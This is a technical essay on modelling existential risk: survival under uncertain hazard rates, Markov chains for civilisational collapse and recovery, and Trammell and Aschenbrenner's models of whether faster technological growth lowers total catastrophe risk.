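That calculation treats the 1% as known. Suppose instead that all 500 technologies carry the same risk, which is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. The chance of surviving them all is then about 31%, whereas using the average risk of 0.55% would give 6%. Even if the dangers are independent of one another, our uncertainty about them is not, because learning that one technology was safer than we feared is evidence about the rest. So under Sittler's urn model, we should consider surviving a billion years nearly impossible only if we are confident that the risk per century will stay above about one in a million.

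But ignorance alone doesn't support Beckstead's 1% either. If every risk from 0% to 100% per century is equally likely, the chance of lasting a billion years is one in ten million. If we instead spread our belief evenly over orders of magnitude, from one in ten billion per century up to 100%, the chance is about 27%. Both distributions are meant to describe someone who knows very little about the rate, yet the resulting chances differ by a factor of nearly three million. Sittler is right that we need to discuss the causes of risk to choose between them, but he hasn't given a reason to be nearly certain that no safe period will ever come.

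A similar problem affects any model with a fixed minimum risk, such as Muñoz Morán's floor of 0.01% a year, which gives humanity a chance of about 10⁻⁴³ of lasting a million years. Under that floor, a civilisation that had already lasted two million years would have the same chance of lasting a third million, even though its survival would be overwhelming evidence that the floor was wrong. A constant risk of one in n per year may be a reasonable assumption for up to about n years, but beyond that it implies that humanity will almost certainly be extinct.

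The objection is correct about probabilities, but it doesn't always make much difference to expected value. Suppose we keep the floor of 0.01% a year but allow a one-in-a-million chance that the annual risk is really one in a million. The chance of lasting a million years rises from 10⁻⁴³ to about 4 in 10 million. If every year has the same value, this adds only about one year to an expected future of 10,000 years. But in Tarsney's cubic model, the same doubt raises the value of the existential-risk grant from 3.3 times that of the health grant to about 51 times.

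## Does a two-outcome model still work if civilisation can collapse and recover?

In the models so far, humanity either survives each period or goes extinct. But a war or pandemic could destroy modern civilisation and leave many people alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines civilisational collapse as a large and persistent decline in the capacities needed to sustain today's global civilisation. A collapse in this sense can last for centuries and still end in recovery.

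Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, thinks that even a catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people, leaving about 800,000, would be fairly unlikely to cause extinction directly. If survivors sometimes rebuild but not always, a two-outcome model is too pessimistic when it counts every collapse as extinction and too optimistic when it ignores collapse. According to *modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, people's views on the odds of recovery already seem to influence where large amounts of money and talent go.

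### Three outcomes and another attempt

A Markov chain is a set of conditions, called states, with a probability of moving from each state to each of the others. The next move depends only on the current state, as in snakes and ladders, where it doesn't matter how a player reached her square.

The smallest useful chain for this problem has four states: the present, lasting safety, extinction and collapse. From the present, civilisation reaches lasting safety with probability s, goes extinct with probability e or collapses with probability c, and the three add up to 1. After a collapse, it recovers with probability ρ and faces the same odds again. Otherwise it never recovers, which is also an existential catastrophe.

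Let P be the chance that civilisation eventually reaches safety. It can get there directly, with probability s. Or it can collapse, recover and then succeed from a position just like today's, with probability c × ρ × P. So P = s + cρP, which rearranges to

P = s/(1 − cρ).

If s is 0.7, e is 0.1, c is 0.2 and ρ is 0.8, then P is 0.7/0.84, or about 0.83.

Two simpler models give bounds on this figure. Counting collapse as extinction sets ρ to 0 and gives a lower bound of 0.70. Counting it as harmless, so that every collapse leads to another attempt, sets ρ to 1 and gives an upper bound of 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. P is therefore between 0.70 and 0.875, whatever the odds of recovery.

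The bounds are close together when collapse is rare. With s at 0.88, e at 0.10 and c at 0.02, the bounds are 0.88 and about 0.90. If collapse is the usual outcome, with c at 0.8 and s and e both at 0.1, the bounds are 0.10 and 0.50, so we have to estimate ρ.

### A harder second attempt

A civilisation that has to rebuild may face worse odds than ours. Let P₂ be the chance that a civilisation reaches safety once it has recovered from a first collapse. Then

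P = s + cρP₂.

For example, suppose the second and every later attempt has a 50% chance of safety, 20% of extinction and 30% of collapse, with ρ still at 0.8. P₂ is then 0.5/0.76, or about 0.66, and P falls from 0.83 to 0.81.

The lower bound of 0.70 holds however bad the later attempts are, because they can only add to the chance of succeeding directly. The upper bound of 0.875 holds if later attempts are no better than the first, but it could fail if survivors learned from the collapse and did better than we would. In that case the only safe upper bound is 1 − e, or 0.90, which counts every collapse as an eventual success. The 0.83 from the original chain is now an upper bound if later attempts are worse and a lower bound if they are better.

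The relative cost of a collapse changes much more than P does. Extinction would reduce the chance of safety from P to zero, while a collapse would reduce it to ρP₂. A collapse is therefore as bad as a fraction

1 − ρP₂/P

of an extinction. That fraction is 20% if later attempts have the same odds as the first, and 35% with the worse odds above. The simpler models put it at 100% or 0%, so they give good bounds on P but no useful guidance on how to divide a budget between preventing extinction and preventing collapse.

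### Cyclical, decay and perils-focused models

*Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (Arepo, 2025) simplifies an earlier family of larger Markov chains. In those chains, success means becoming an interstellar civilisation, and the technological stages on the way are preindustrial, industrial, a time of perils and multiplanetary.

In the cyclical model, a civilisation at a given stage has the same odds no matter how many earlier ones have collapsed. The four-state chain has the same assumption, but the cyclical model's extra stages let the answer depend on how far civilisation falls.

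In the decay model, the odds of success also depend on the number of earlier collapses, because each civilisation may use up coal, phosphorus and other resources that the next one needs. If the odds worsen quickly, humanity will run out of good attempts before it runs out of time. Conserving reusable resources may then do more good than speeding up recovery, and a nuclear war that destroys resources is worse than a pandemic that leaves them intact. If the odds worsen slowly but each attempt is unlikely to succeed, humanity may need hundreds of attempts, and even a small harm that persists through all of them can do a lot of damage.

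The perils-focused model divides the time of perils into years of progress, so unlike the four-state chain, it can include setbacks much smaller than a collapse. For example, if an economic depression delays progress by ten years while the risk of collapse is 0.2% a year, it lowers the chance of getting through the perils without a collapse by about 2%. If a collapse would reduce the chance of eventual success by a fifth, the depression lowers the expected long-term value by about 0.4%.

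Two calculators implement these ideas. The simple one uses a version of the cyclical model in which today's time of perils has different odds from later ones. The full one allows for decay and small setbacks. The table shows some results, including one based on inputs from David Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, which works on feeding people after global catastrophes.

| Calculator and inputs | Chance of success now | Chance after a fall to preindustrial technology | Cost of that fall as a share of extinction |
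| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple, early guesses | 52% | 23% | 56% |
| Full, pessimistic | 38% | 22% | 44% |
| Full, optimistic | 70% | 59% | 17% |
| Full, Denkenberger | 62% | 45% | 27% |

The inputs are guesses, so the spread reflects how much a few people's assumptions differ, and the true value could lie outside it. How far civilisation falls also matters. With the optimistic inputs, a fall to industrial technology is only 2% as bad as extinction, compared with 17% for a fall to preindustrial technology. A model with a single collapse state has to average the two.

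### How much harder could it get?

The fruit-picking essay reduces all this to two formulas. If the risk of collapse is r per year and the time of perils lasts N years, the chance of getting through it is (1 − r)^N. Each later civilisation has fewer easily reached resources, so it develops more slowly and spends longer in danger. The essay multiplies the length of the perils by a "friction" factor F after each collapse, which makes the chance for the k-th civilisation

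(1 − r)^(N × F^(k−1)).

With r at 0.1% and N at 120 years, counted from 1945, our civilisation has about 40 dangerous years left and a 96% chance of getting through them. If F is 16, the next civilisation needs 1,920 years and has a 15% chance. Arepo concludes that a collapse would then be about 84% as bad as extinction. If F is 1.4, the next civilisation's chance is 84%, and the same calculation gives about 12%. Some of that loss is unrelated to resources. Even with no friction, the next civilisation would have only an 89% chance, because it would have to repeat the 80 dangerous years we have already survived.

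This calculation leaves out third and later attempts. That makes almost no difference when F is 16, because a third attempt would last more than 30,000 years and almost certainly fail. But it makes a large difference when F is 1.4. If recovery always followed collapse, the chance that at least one later civilisation succeeded would be over 99.9%, so a collapse would barely reduce the chance of eventual success. When friction is low, the harm from a collapse therefore depends mainly on whether people recover at all.

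The philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance of recovery at 95% or more with current natural resources, and at less than 90% if the easily accessible fossil fuels are gone. In the four-state chain, P is 0.86 when ρ is 0.95, and 0.85 when ρ is 0.90. Arepo objects that such estimates cover only the return to dangerous technology, and that little if any research covers what happens after that.

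*Fruit-picking as an existential risk* doesn't fill that gap. Arepo admits that friction is extremely hard to estimate, even to within orders of magnitude. Rodriguez and the researcher Carl Shulman have suggested that rebuilding might be as easy as the first time, or easier, because we would leave so much material behind. Arepo replies that much of the metal would corrode within about 500 years. He also grants that the argument is irrelevant if artificial general intelligence arrives within little more than a decade and either kills everyone or solves all our other problems. He recommends treating collapse as almost as urgent as extinction. A critic in the comments objected that this depends on the numbers, and the examples with F at 16 and 1.4 support that objection.

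### Adding time to the chain

A continuous-time Markov chain replaces each probability with a rate, which works like a hazard rate for one move. If the rates are constant, this replacement doesn't affect the eventual outcome. For example, rates of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 per century for safety, extinction and collapse give the same P of 0.83 as before. Doubling all three rates halves the average wait but doesn't change P.

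Rates do help us see what ρ depends on. Suppose that recovery takes T years on average and that survivors face a natural extinction risk of μ per year. If both rates are constant, the chance that recovery comes first is

ρ = 1/(1 + μT).

Humanity's survival record is useful here because survivors of a deep collapse might live somewhat like earlier humans. At the loosest bound on natural extinction risk, 1 in 14,000 a year, ρ is 93% if recovery takes 1,000 years and 58% if it takes 10,000. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it is 99% and 90%. These figures account only for natural extinction, not for lasting damage from the catastrophe or the possibility that people survive but never rebuild.

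*Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2023) applies the method to Ord's risk estimates, with illustrative assumptions about timing. Ord puts the risks from nuclear war and climate change at 0.1% each over a century. In the model, nuclear risk peaks early and climate risk doubles every ten years. Nuclear war is then slightly more likely than climate change to be what ends humanity, because something else may already have done so by the time climate risk is high. Eliminating nuclear war lowers the total risk by only 0.08 percentage points, because something else may end humanity instead. The method can also include states such as 3°C of warming, which may make other dangers worse without being an existential catastrophe.

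Its main weakness is that, like a constant hazard, it is memoryless. How long a society has been in ruins doesn't affect its chance of recovering next year, unless the modeller adds more states or lets the rates change over time.

More detail doesn't necessarily bring estimates closer together. Sepulveda-Jimenez compares a continuous-time chain with a time-of-perils model and a model in which risk depends on technological capability and governance. The median chance of an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years ranges from about 1% to 49%, almost entirely because the models have different structures.

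P also doesn't reflect how long people spend in a collapsed state. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulate ten possible futures over 1,000 years and measure the share of that time when civilisation is active. Their equations don't include permanent extinction, so recovery always follows collapse. In one scenario, the initial resources last about 615 years. Civilisation then lies dormant for 70 years and restarts with 35% of the original stock, which lasts about 215 years. On average, civilisation is active 87% of the time in this scenario, compared with 38% in the worst one.

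In most of the scenarios that involve collapse, the share of resources restored afterwards and the speed at which civilisation uses them up matter most. Small changes in either can have large effects near certain thresholds. Blanco and colleagues had no data for most of the inputs and chose them to fit the scenarios, so the thresholds illustrate what could happen but can't be used to estimate how close we are to them.

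### When can we merge states?

A modeller can merge the states of a Markov chain into groups and still have a Markov chain if the original chain is lumpable. This requires that, for any two groups A and B, every state in A has the same total probability of moving into B at the next step. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) describes this standard criterion as necessary and sufficient.

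Suppose half of all collapses follow wars and half follow pandemics. If civilisation has an 80% chance of recovering from either kind and otherwise never recovers, we can merge the two kinds into one collapse state without changing any answer about safety, extinction or collapse as a whole.

If the chance of recovery is 70% after a war and 90% after a pandemic, the two collapsed states fail the lumpability test. The merged chain gives civilisation a 67% chance of eventual safety after any collapse, when the true figures are 58% after a war and 75% after a pandemic. Yet it still gives the right P from the present, 0.83, because the 80% chance of recovery it uses is the correct average. Michel and Siegle (2024) point out in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* that lumpability is sufficient but not necessary for zero error.

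This agreement depends on the even split between wars and pandemics. A programme that turned half of all war collapses into successes, in this and every later attempt, would raise P to 0.857, while the same programme for pandemics would raise it to 0.847. The merged chain gives 0.852 for both, so we can't use it to tell which programme is better.

Michel and Siegle also bound the error from an imperfect merger. When the merged model is itself a Markov chain, the total error in its probabilities grows by at most a fixed amount per step. If the mismatch is small, the bound can guarantee a good approximation for a few steps, but after thousands of steps it may be too large to rule out any error.

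The two-outcome model that counts collapse as extinction merges those two states. Recovery from extinction is impossible, so the merger passes the test only if recovery from collapse is also impossible (ρ = 0). The cyclical model merges all civilisations at the same technological stage, and passes only if the number of earlier collapses does not affect the odds. In the simulation by Blanco and colleagues, merging all active civilisations into one state would fail the test, because a civilisation with a full stock of resources may have centuries left while one with an almost empty stock is about to collapse.

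## Does faster technological progress still lower total risk in a fuller economic model?

The Markov chains in the previous section, like every model before them, take the chances of catastrophe as given. They leave out the possibility that richer societies may choose to buy more safety, which is one reason to expect risk to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model that choice. They start from the model in the first section, in which risk depends only on technology, then add safety policy, and then the danger of making discoveries. At each step they ask whether faster progress makes an eventual catastrophe more or less likely.

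### When risk depends only on technology

Let A be the level of technology, which keeps rising, and let the hazard rate be δ(A). We normally find cumulative risk, X, by adding up the hazard over time, but we can also add it up over levels of technology. Civilisation takes a time of dA/(dA/dt) to cross a small range of technology dA, so

X = ∫ δ(A_t) dt = ∫ δ(A) × 1/(dA/dt) dA.

The second integral runs over every level from today's upwards, however fast civilisation moves through them. Speed affects only the factor 1/(dA/dt), the time spent at each level. Faster progress makes this factor smaller, so X falls if X was finite.

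Suppose civilisation needs 200 years at the present rate of progress to get through a dangerous stage of technology, with a catastrophe hazard of 0.1% a year during that stage and a negligible hazard afterwards. The cumulative hazard is 0.2, so the chance of surviving for ever is e^(−0.2), or 82%. Doubling the rate of progress shortens the stage to 100 years and raises the chance to 90%, while halving the rate lowers it to 67%. If progress stops permanently partway through, the hazard remains 0.1% a year and catastrophe is eventually certain.

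If X is infinite, it stays infinite when part of the danger is skipped, so catastrophe remains certain after a temporary acceleration. A permanent acceleration sometimes makes X finite. Suppose the hazard is 0.2/A per century and technology grows as 1 + t, with t in centuries. The hazard is then 0.2/(1 + t), as in the first section, and catastrophe is certain. It remains certain if the speed doubles permanently, because the area under 0.2/(1 + 2t) is also infinite. But if technology grows exponentially at 1% a year, the hazard becomes 0.2e^(−t), the area is 0.2, and the chance of surviving for ever is again 82%.

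An acceleration can lower total risk and still make the coming decades more dangerous. If δ(A) is now rising, faster progress brings the riskier levels of technology sooner, and people alive at the time would experience only the increase in risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down.

The result is about the chance of never suffering a catastrophe. It does not always hold for expected duration, which most of the earlier models use. Suppose the hazard is 0.01% a year for the next 1,000 years and 1% a year after that. Catastrophe is eventually certain, and civilisation can expect to last about 1,040 years. If progress is twice as fast and the 1% hazard arrives after 500 years, catastrophe is still certain, but the expected duration falls to about 580 years. So when X is infinite, acceleration has no effect on the chance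 of lasting for ever, but it can still shorten the expected duration.

### When safety keeps its own timetable

The proof needs everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it doesn't:

δ = A·x, with x = (1 + t)^(−2).

Here x stands for policies and tools that make the world safer over time, however fast the rest of technology advances. Let technology grow as (1 + t)^k. The hazard is then (1 + t)^(k−2), and the area under it is 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1 and infinite otherwise.

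With k at 0, technology stands still and the chance of surviving forever is 37%. At 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance is about 14%. The chance falls to about one in 22,000 at 0.9, and at 1.5 catastrophe is certain. Stopping technological progress is the safest of these options because safety keeps improving without it, whereas in the first model stopping makes catastrophe certain.

The change of variables no longer helps because the hazard at a given level of technology now depends on the date. A civilisation that reaches a dangerous level early does so with less developed safeguards.

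These two models are opposite extremes. In the first, a speed-up brings forward every safeguard along with every danger, and in the second it brings forward only the dangers. Most real accelerations probably fall between them. Faster research in biology brings forward vaccines as well as pathogens, but negotiating a treaty may take ten years however fast research moves. Whether faster progress lowers total risk depends on how much of our safety comes from protections that arrive sooner when research speeds up, such as vaccines, rather than from those that don't, such as treaties.

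### A planner who can buy safety

Safety policy could also respond to technology. In the next model, A is the most that society could consume, and a planner chooses the fraction x that it actually consumes. Consumption is C = Ax, and society gives up the rest to reduce risk, either by spending on safety or by banning dangerous products. The hazard is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration sets α to 1 and β to 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard if x stays the same, and halving x divides the hazard by four. This is deliberately pessimistic about technology, which never makes the world safer unless policy changes.

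They also assume that β is greater than α. Since x = C/A, the hazard in the illustration equals δ̄C²/A, so a society that kept its consumption constant and put all its growth into safety would become steadily safer. If β were no greater than α, even this policy wouldn't reduce the hazard, and catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell towards zero.

The planner discounts the future, at 2% a year in the illustration, so she has no special concern for the distant future. How much she gives up depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Doubling consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if γ is 1, and divides it by about 2.8 if γ is 1.5.

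At first society is poor, extra consumption is worth a lot and the future is worth relatively little, so the planner sets x to 1 and the hazard rises with technology. Later she gives up consumption until a further sacrifice would cost as much as the safety it buys. At that point

δ = C^(1−γ)/(βv),

where v is the value of civilisation's future. With γ at 1.5, this is 1/(2v√C). The value v can't grow beyond a fixed limit in this case, because the benefit of extra consumption is itself limited. So once v is close to that limit, the hazard halves each time consumption quadruples.

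The hazard therefore rises and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have used it to describe pollution in growing economies. In *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner gives the intuition that we sacrifice far more to prevent deaths than people did a century ago because we are richer.

Whether the hazard falls fast enough for survival to be possible depends on γ. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially, and survival is possible. If γ is 1, v grows in proportion to time, so the hazard falls only as 1/t and catastrophe is certain. If γ is below 1, C^(1−γ) and v grow at the same rate, and the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several empirical studies that put γ above 1.

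Their simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks at about 0.18% around 2049. From today, the chance of surviving forever is about 65%, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.43. Only about 0.035 of that comes before the peak. In the long run the hazard falls by 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. The time of perils therefore ends much more slowly than in Thorstad's version, where the risk drops suddenly.

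The planner also gives up a lot of consumption for safety. Technology grows by 2% a year, but in the long run consumption grows by only 0.8%, so the fraction of potential consumption that people enjoy falls by about 70% each century. But before 2049, she spends nothing on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this doesn't fit the past century, in which safety efforts and risk have arguably risen together. Changing the hazard function near x = 1 can fix this without affecting the long-run results.

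Acceleration lowers risk in this model for the same reason as before, and also because people who expect faster growth value the future more and may therefore accept stricter safety policy today. But a realistic acceleration has only a modest effect. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, the same as lowering the hazard at every date by 2.6% of its level.

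Greater patience can reduce risk more than growth does. In the long run of the simulation, permanently raising technology by 10% lowers the hazard by about 2%, while dividing the planner's discount rate by 1.1 lowers it by about 7%. With the same α and β, growth has the larger effect only if γ is above 3.

Slow technological growth may not be enough to make survival possible. If technology grew as a power of time, t^k, k would have to be above 5 in the illustration. But in the first model, any unbounded growth might be enough, depending on how the hazard changes with technology.

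### Results that don't need these formulas

The illustration depends on particular formulas, so its 65% is not a forecast. In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner test how much of the result holds without the specific formulas for technology and the hazard. They keep the planner and the same kind of preferences, with γ above 1. The hazard can be almost any smooth function of A and x that meets three main conditions: a society that gave up all its consumption would be perfectly safe, extra sacrifices never bring increasing returns, and a 1% rise in x raises the hazard by at least as large a percentage as a 1% rise in A.

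The result about acceleration holds for every such function, whether cumulative risk under the planner's policy is finite or infinite.

The possibility of survival is less robust. If consumption grows without limit, the hazard must fall to zero, because otherwise the planner could do better by trading more consumption for safety once extra consumption adds almost nothing to welfare. But the hazard may fall too slowly for survival to be possible. With γ at 1.5, survival is possible if consumption eventually grows in proportion to time raised to a power greater than 2.

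The hazard function δ = Ax meets all the conditions and still makes catastrophe certain when technology grows exponentially. The hazard equals consumption, Ax, so society can become safer only by becoming poorer. The counterexample used the same hazard function, but here a planner chooses x. Her policy prevents acceleration from raising cumulative risk, but it can't make survival possible. So in these models, we can know that acceleration won't raise cumulative risk without knowing whether it will lower it.

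"Acceleration" here means moving faster through a range of technology levels. This isn't always the same as making technology permanently 10% better. If technology were about to stand still for a century, for example, a 10% jump would leave society at a more dangerous level for the whole century and could raise total risk.

### When making discoveries is dangerous

All of these hazards are state risks, so it isn't surprising that faster progress lowers total risk. To include the transition risk from dangerous experiments, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by (dA/dt)^ζ, so that the hazard depends on the speed of progress.

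Without any policy response, doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time it lasts, so it multiplies cumulative risk by 2^(ζ−1). The table applies this to a stretch of technology with a cumulative risk of 0.2 at the present speed, or an 82% chance of survival, as in the first example.

| ζ | Cumulative risk at twice the speed | Chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
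| 0 (state risk only) | 0.10 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 87% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 82% |
| 1.5 | 0.28 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 67% |

When ζ is 1, each experiment carries the same risk whether it is run alone or alongside others, so running experiments sooner doesn't change total risk. The economist Charles Jones makes this assumption in his "Russian roulette" model of technology. When ζ is above 1, acceleration raises total risk because experiments are more dangerous together than in sequence, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from the first before starting the second.

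If all risk comes from making discoveries, a society that stops making them faces no further risk, whatever ζ is. Slowing down doesn't have this effect, because the society still runs every experiment eventually.

Once a planner has started giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the illustration's numbers. Faster progress makes each year more dangerous, so she gives up more consumption, which reduces the risk from every experiment under way. Until she starts, the threshold is still 1. In the simulation she doesn't start until 2049, so someone who took its dates literally couldn't use the higher threshold to argue for acceleration today.

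The higher threshold also depends on one safety measure protecting against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does this, since it costs the same however many laboratories are active, whereas every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the model overstates how often such shared measures are available, and they expect that acceleration would not lower transition risk in some other plausible models.

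### The growth rate that minimises risk

When state risk and transition risk are both present, there may be a best speed. Suppose that at today's speed, crossing a dangerous stretch of technology involves a state risk of S and a transition risk of T. At s times today's speed, and with ζ at 2, cumulative risk is

X = S/s + T·s.

This is lowest when s = √(S/T). The table shows the chance of survival in two worlds with the same total risk today.

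| Speed relative to today | S = 0.2, T = 0.05 | S = 0.05, T = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 13% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 82% |
| 1 | 78% | 78% |
| 2 | 82% | 65% |
| 4 | 78% | 44% |

The best speed is twice today's in the first world and half of today's in the second. In both worlds, the chance of survival approaches zero as the speed approaches zero, because S/s grows without limit.

The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, concludes that the technology growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high", and that below this rate there is no trade-off between consumption and safety. In a 2024 working paper, they had written that acceleration typically lowers the risk of ever suffering a catastrophe. The new wording is more cautious because it allows for the possibility that growth is already too fast.

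The best rate of progress can be finite, but it is positive as long as there is any state risk. This rules out stopping for ever, but slowing down can still make survival more likely. In the second world above, halving the speed of progress raises the chance of survival from 78% to 82%. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the new version, quotes a passage explaining that the best rate is positive and concludes that slowing progress usually makes the collapse of civilisation more likely, which doesn't follow. Whether we should speed up depends on how large state risk is compared with transition risk, and how sharply transition risk rises with speed.

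Even the claim that the best rate of technological progress is positive depends on state risk staying above zero when progress stops. In the earlier counterexample, safety kept improving on its own, and stopping progress was the best of the options.

### The first version of the model

Aschenbrenner began this work alone with a 2019 draft, which became a working paper in 2020. The draft's model has separate sectors for consumption and safety, each with its own workers and scientists. The hazard is proportional to C^a/H^b, where C is total consumption and H is the total output of the safety sector. If a is greater than b, doubling both C and H raises the hazard. Aschenbrenner thinks a is probably greater than b, because risk has risen over the past century even though the share of output spent on safety seems to have risen too.

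Economic growth in this model comes from people's ideas and depends on population growth. Let θ be the long-run growth in output per person that each 1% of population growth produces. Estimates of θ range from 0.5 to 2. If (a − b)/b is greater than θ, the hazard grows faster than safety technology can reduce it, even if nearly everyone works on safety. The table leaves out borderline cases.

| | Fixed share of resources for safety | Planner, γ above 1 | Planner, γ of 1 or less |
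| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a below b | Survival possible | Survival possible | Survival possible |
| a above b, (a − b)/b below θ | Catastrophe certain | Survival possible | Catastrophe certain |
| (a − b)/b above θ | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |

Aschenbrenner calls the bottom row "surprisingly possible". His simulation uses a = 0.4 and b = 0.3. If θ were 0.5, raising a to just over 0.45 would make catastrophe certain, and nobody can measure a that accurately. He sets the bottom row aside partly because nothing we do in that case could change the chance of surviving forever. But someone who also values a longer finite future would still have reason to reduce risk.

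In the middle row, with γ at 1.5, the hazard again rises and then falls. It is about 0.1% a year today, as in the later simulation, but the chance of surviving for ever is 19.3%, compared with 65% there. The cumulative risk is 1.65, nearly four times the later simulation's 0.43. Both simulations use the same discount rate and γ, so the difference comes from the structure of the models and the other guessed values. Lasting acceleration lowers total risk in both. In the earlier simulation, thirty years of 2% population growth, instead of 1%, raise the chance of survival from 19.3% to 20.8%.

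A temporary boom instead lowers the chance of survival. If population grows by 2% a year for 40 years and then not at all for 40 years, it returns to its original path, and the chance of survival falls by about 0.17 percentage points because society has spent time at a more dangerous level without reaching safer levels any sooner. The lasting acceleration also makes the world more dangerous at first, for hundreds of years in the simulation. Someone measuring risk during that time would conclude that growth had been a mistake, so evidence from a few centuries could hardly test the theory.

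### Which objections do the later versions answer?

Thorstad considers the 2020 model the best argument for the time of perils. According to *Summary*, a forum digest of *High risk, low reward*, he objects that the model makes risk depend on consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from advancing technology. In that case, a society could consume less and still be just as exposed to engineered pathogens.

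The later versions largely address this criticism by putting technology directly into the hazard function, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the newer model is robust to it. But the later versions still assume that a large enough sacrifice can achieve any degree of safety. If some technology let a few people kill everyone and no amount of spending could stop them, the hazard rate would always stay above some positive level, so catastrophe would eventually be certain.

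Another objection is that using a planner assumes there will be no conflict or failures of coordination. Carl Shulman made this point in a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), the EA Forum post in which Aschenbrenner announced his draft. Safety is a global public good, so each country gains only part of the benefit of its own spending and has a reason to leave the spending to others. Aschenbrenner had acknowledged this in the draft, but thought the planner's choices might roughly approximate what institutions would do in the long run.

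The later versions make the importance of this problem clearer but don't solve it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that slowing technology can lower cumulative state risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth. Their counterexample shows what such a failure could look like. They also cite work by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley arguing that current policy is far from optimal even by conventional standards. From that work, they calculate that β is at least 87 at today's level of spending, so giving up 1% of consumption would cut the hazard by more than half. If that is roughly right, governments are passing up large reductions in risk at little cost, and we have less reason to expect them to behave like the planner as they get richer.

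A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that risk may still be low now, with a very high peak ahead, in which case stagnation might be better than continuing. The reply in the later versions is that any constant positive hazard makes catastrophe certain eventually. That reply is decisive only for someone who cares solely about surviving forever. Suppose the hazard is 0.01% a year now and a cumulative hazard of 5 lies ahead. Continuing gives a 0.7% chance of reaching safety, while stagnation gives an expected 10,000 years before catastrophe. If every year has the same value and we ignore the years spent crossing the peak, continuing is better only if the safe future would last more than about 1.5 million years.

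Few people who want to slow technology want to stop it forever. In the later simulation, a ten-year pause at today's level would add about 0.01 to a cumulative risk of 0.43. The pause would lower total risk if safety work during it cut the later risk by more than 2 or 3%. Whether it could depends on how much safety work can continue while other technology is paused, which the model doesn't show.

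*Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, part of a forum series on the 2020 paper, points out that such abstract models work for some systems and fail for others, and that nobody yet knows how well they work for existential risk. The series still recommends developing them further because the stakes are high and general models may provide insights that detailed ones miss.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concludes from Jones's and Aschenbrenner's work that safety may deserve more attention than faster growth, because societies should increasingly favour safety as they become richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't dispute this. In their model, the planner lowers risk by regulating dangerous technology ever more strictly, and growth helps partly because it brings strict regulation sooner.

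Their result also doesn't count against delaying a particular technology, because it applies to speeding up or slowing down all technology together. They accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the overall speed of research. Philip Trammell is now studying how the order in which technologies arrive, as well as their speed, affects the risk of catastrophe, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

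## Can we tell whether a risk is worth taking without forecasting the future?

Governments usually make decisions about one technology at a time rather than about the speed of all technology. When a technology might greatly improve life but might also kill everyone, deciding whether the risk is worth taking doesn't always require a forecast of the whole future. Extinction would destroy the same future that success would improve, and *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (Ord 2024) shows that the value of that future sometimes cancels out of the comparison. People can then agree on the largest acceptable risk even if they disagree about how long humanity will last and how much distant generations matter.

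### The break-even point

Let u(t) be the average person's wellbeing at time t, on a scale where zero means that extra time alive is neither good nor bad. The expected value of the future is

V = ∫₀^∞ S(t) · d(t) · n(t) · u(t) dt,

where S(t) is the survival curve, n(t) is the population and d(t) is a discount factor for people who care less about a benefit simply because it comes later. Most philosophers reject this kind of discounting, while economists often use a rate of about 1% a year. The difference is enormous. At 1%, damage that starts in 500 years and lasts a billion years is less bad than one year of the same damage today.

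Now suppose that a technology would multiply wellbeing at every date by k, and that humanity has a chance s of surviving its arrival. Because k is the same at every date, it comes outside the integral, and the future is worth kV if humanity survives. Extinction is worth nothing. Developing the technology is therefore worth skV, while never developing it is worth V, and the two are equal when

s = 1/k.

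V no longer appears, so the result doesn't depend on the discount rate, the population or the later risk that determine V. If a technology makes life k times as good, the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 1/k, which is 50% if life becomes twice as good and 9% if it becomes a tenth better.

For example, suppose that extinction risk is 0.1% a year forever and k is 1.25. Someone who doesn't discount values the future without the technology at 1,000 years of present wellbeing, and someone who discounts at 1% a year values it at about 91 years. If the technology carries a 20% risk of extinction, it multiplies both figures by 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, so neither person has a reason to prefer either option.

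We can compare safety work with other improvements in the same way. Cutting this century's extinction risk from 20% to 18% raises the chance of surviving the century from 80% to 82%, which raises V by 2.5%. The cut is therefore worth as much as a permanent 2.5% rise in wellbeing, whether V is four centuries or four million.

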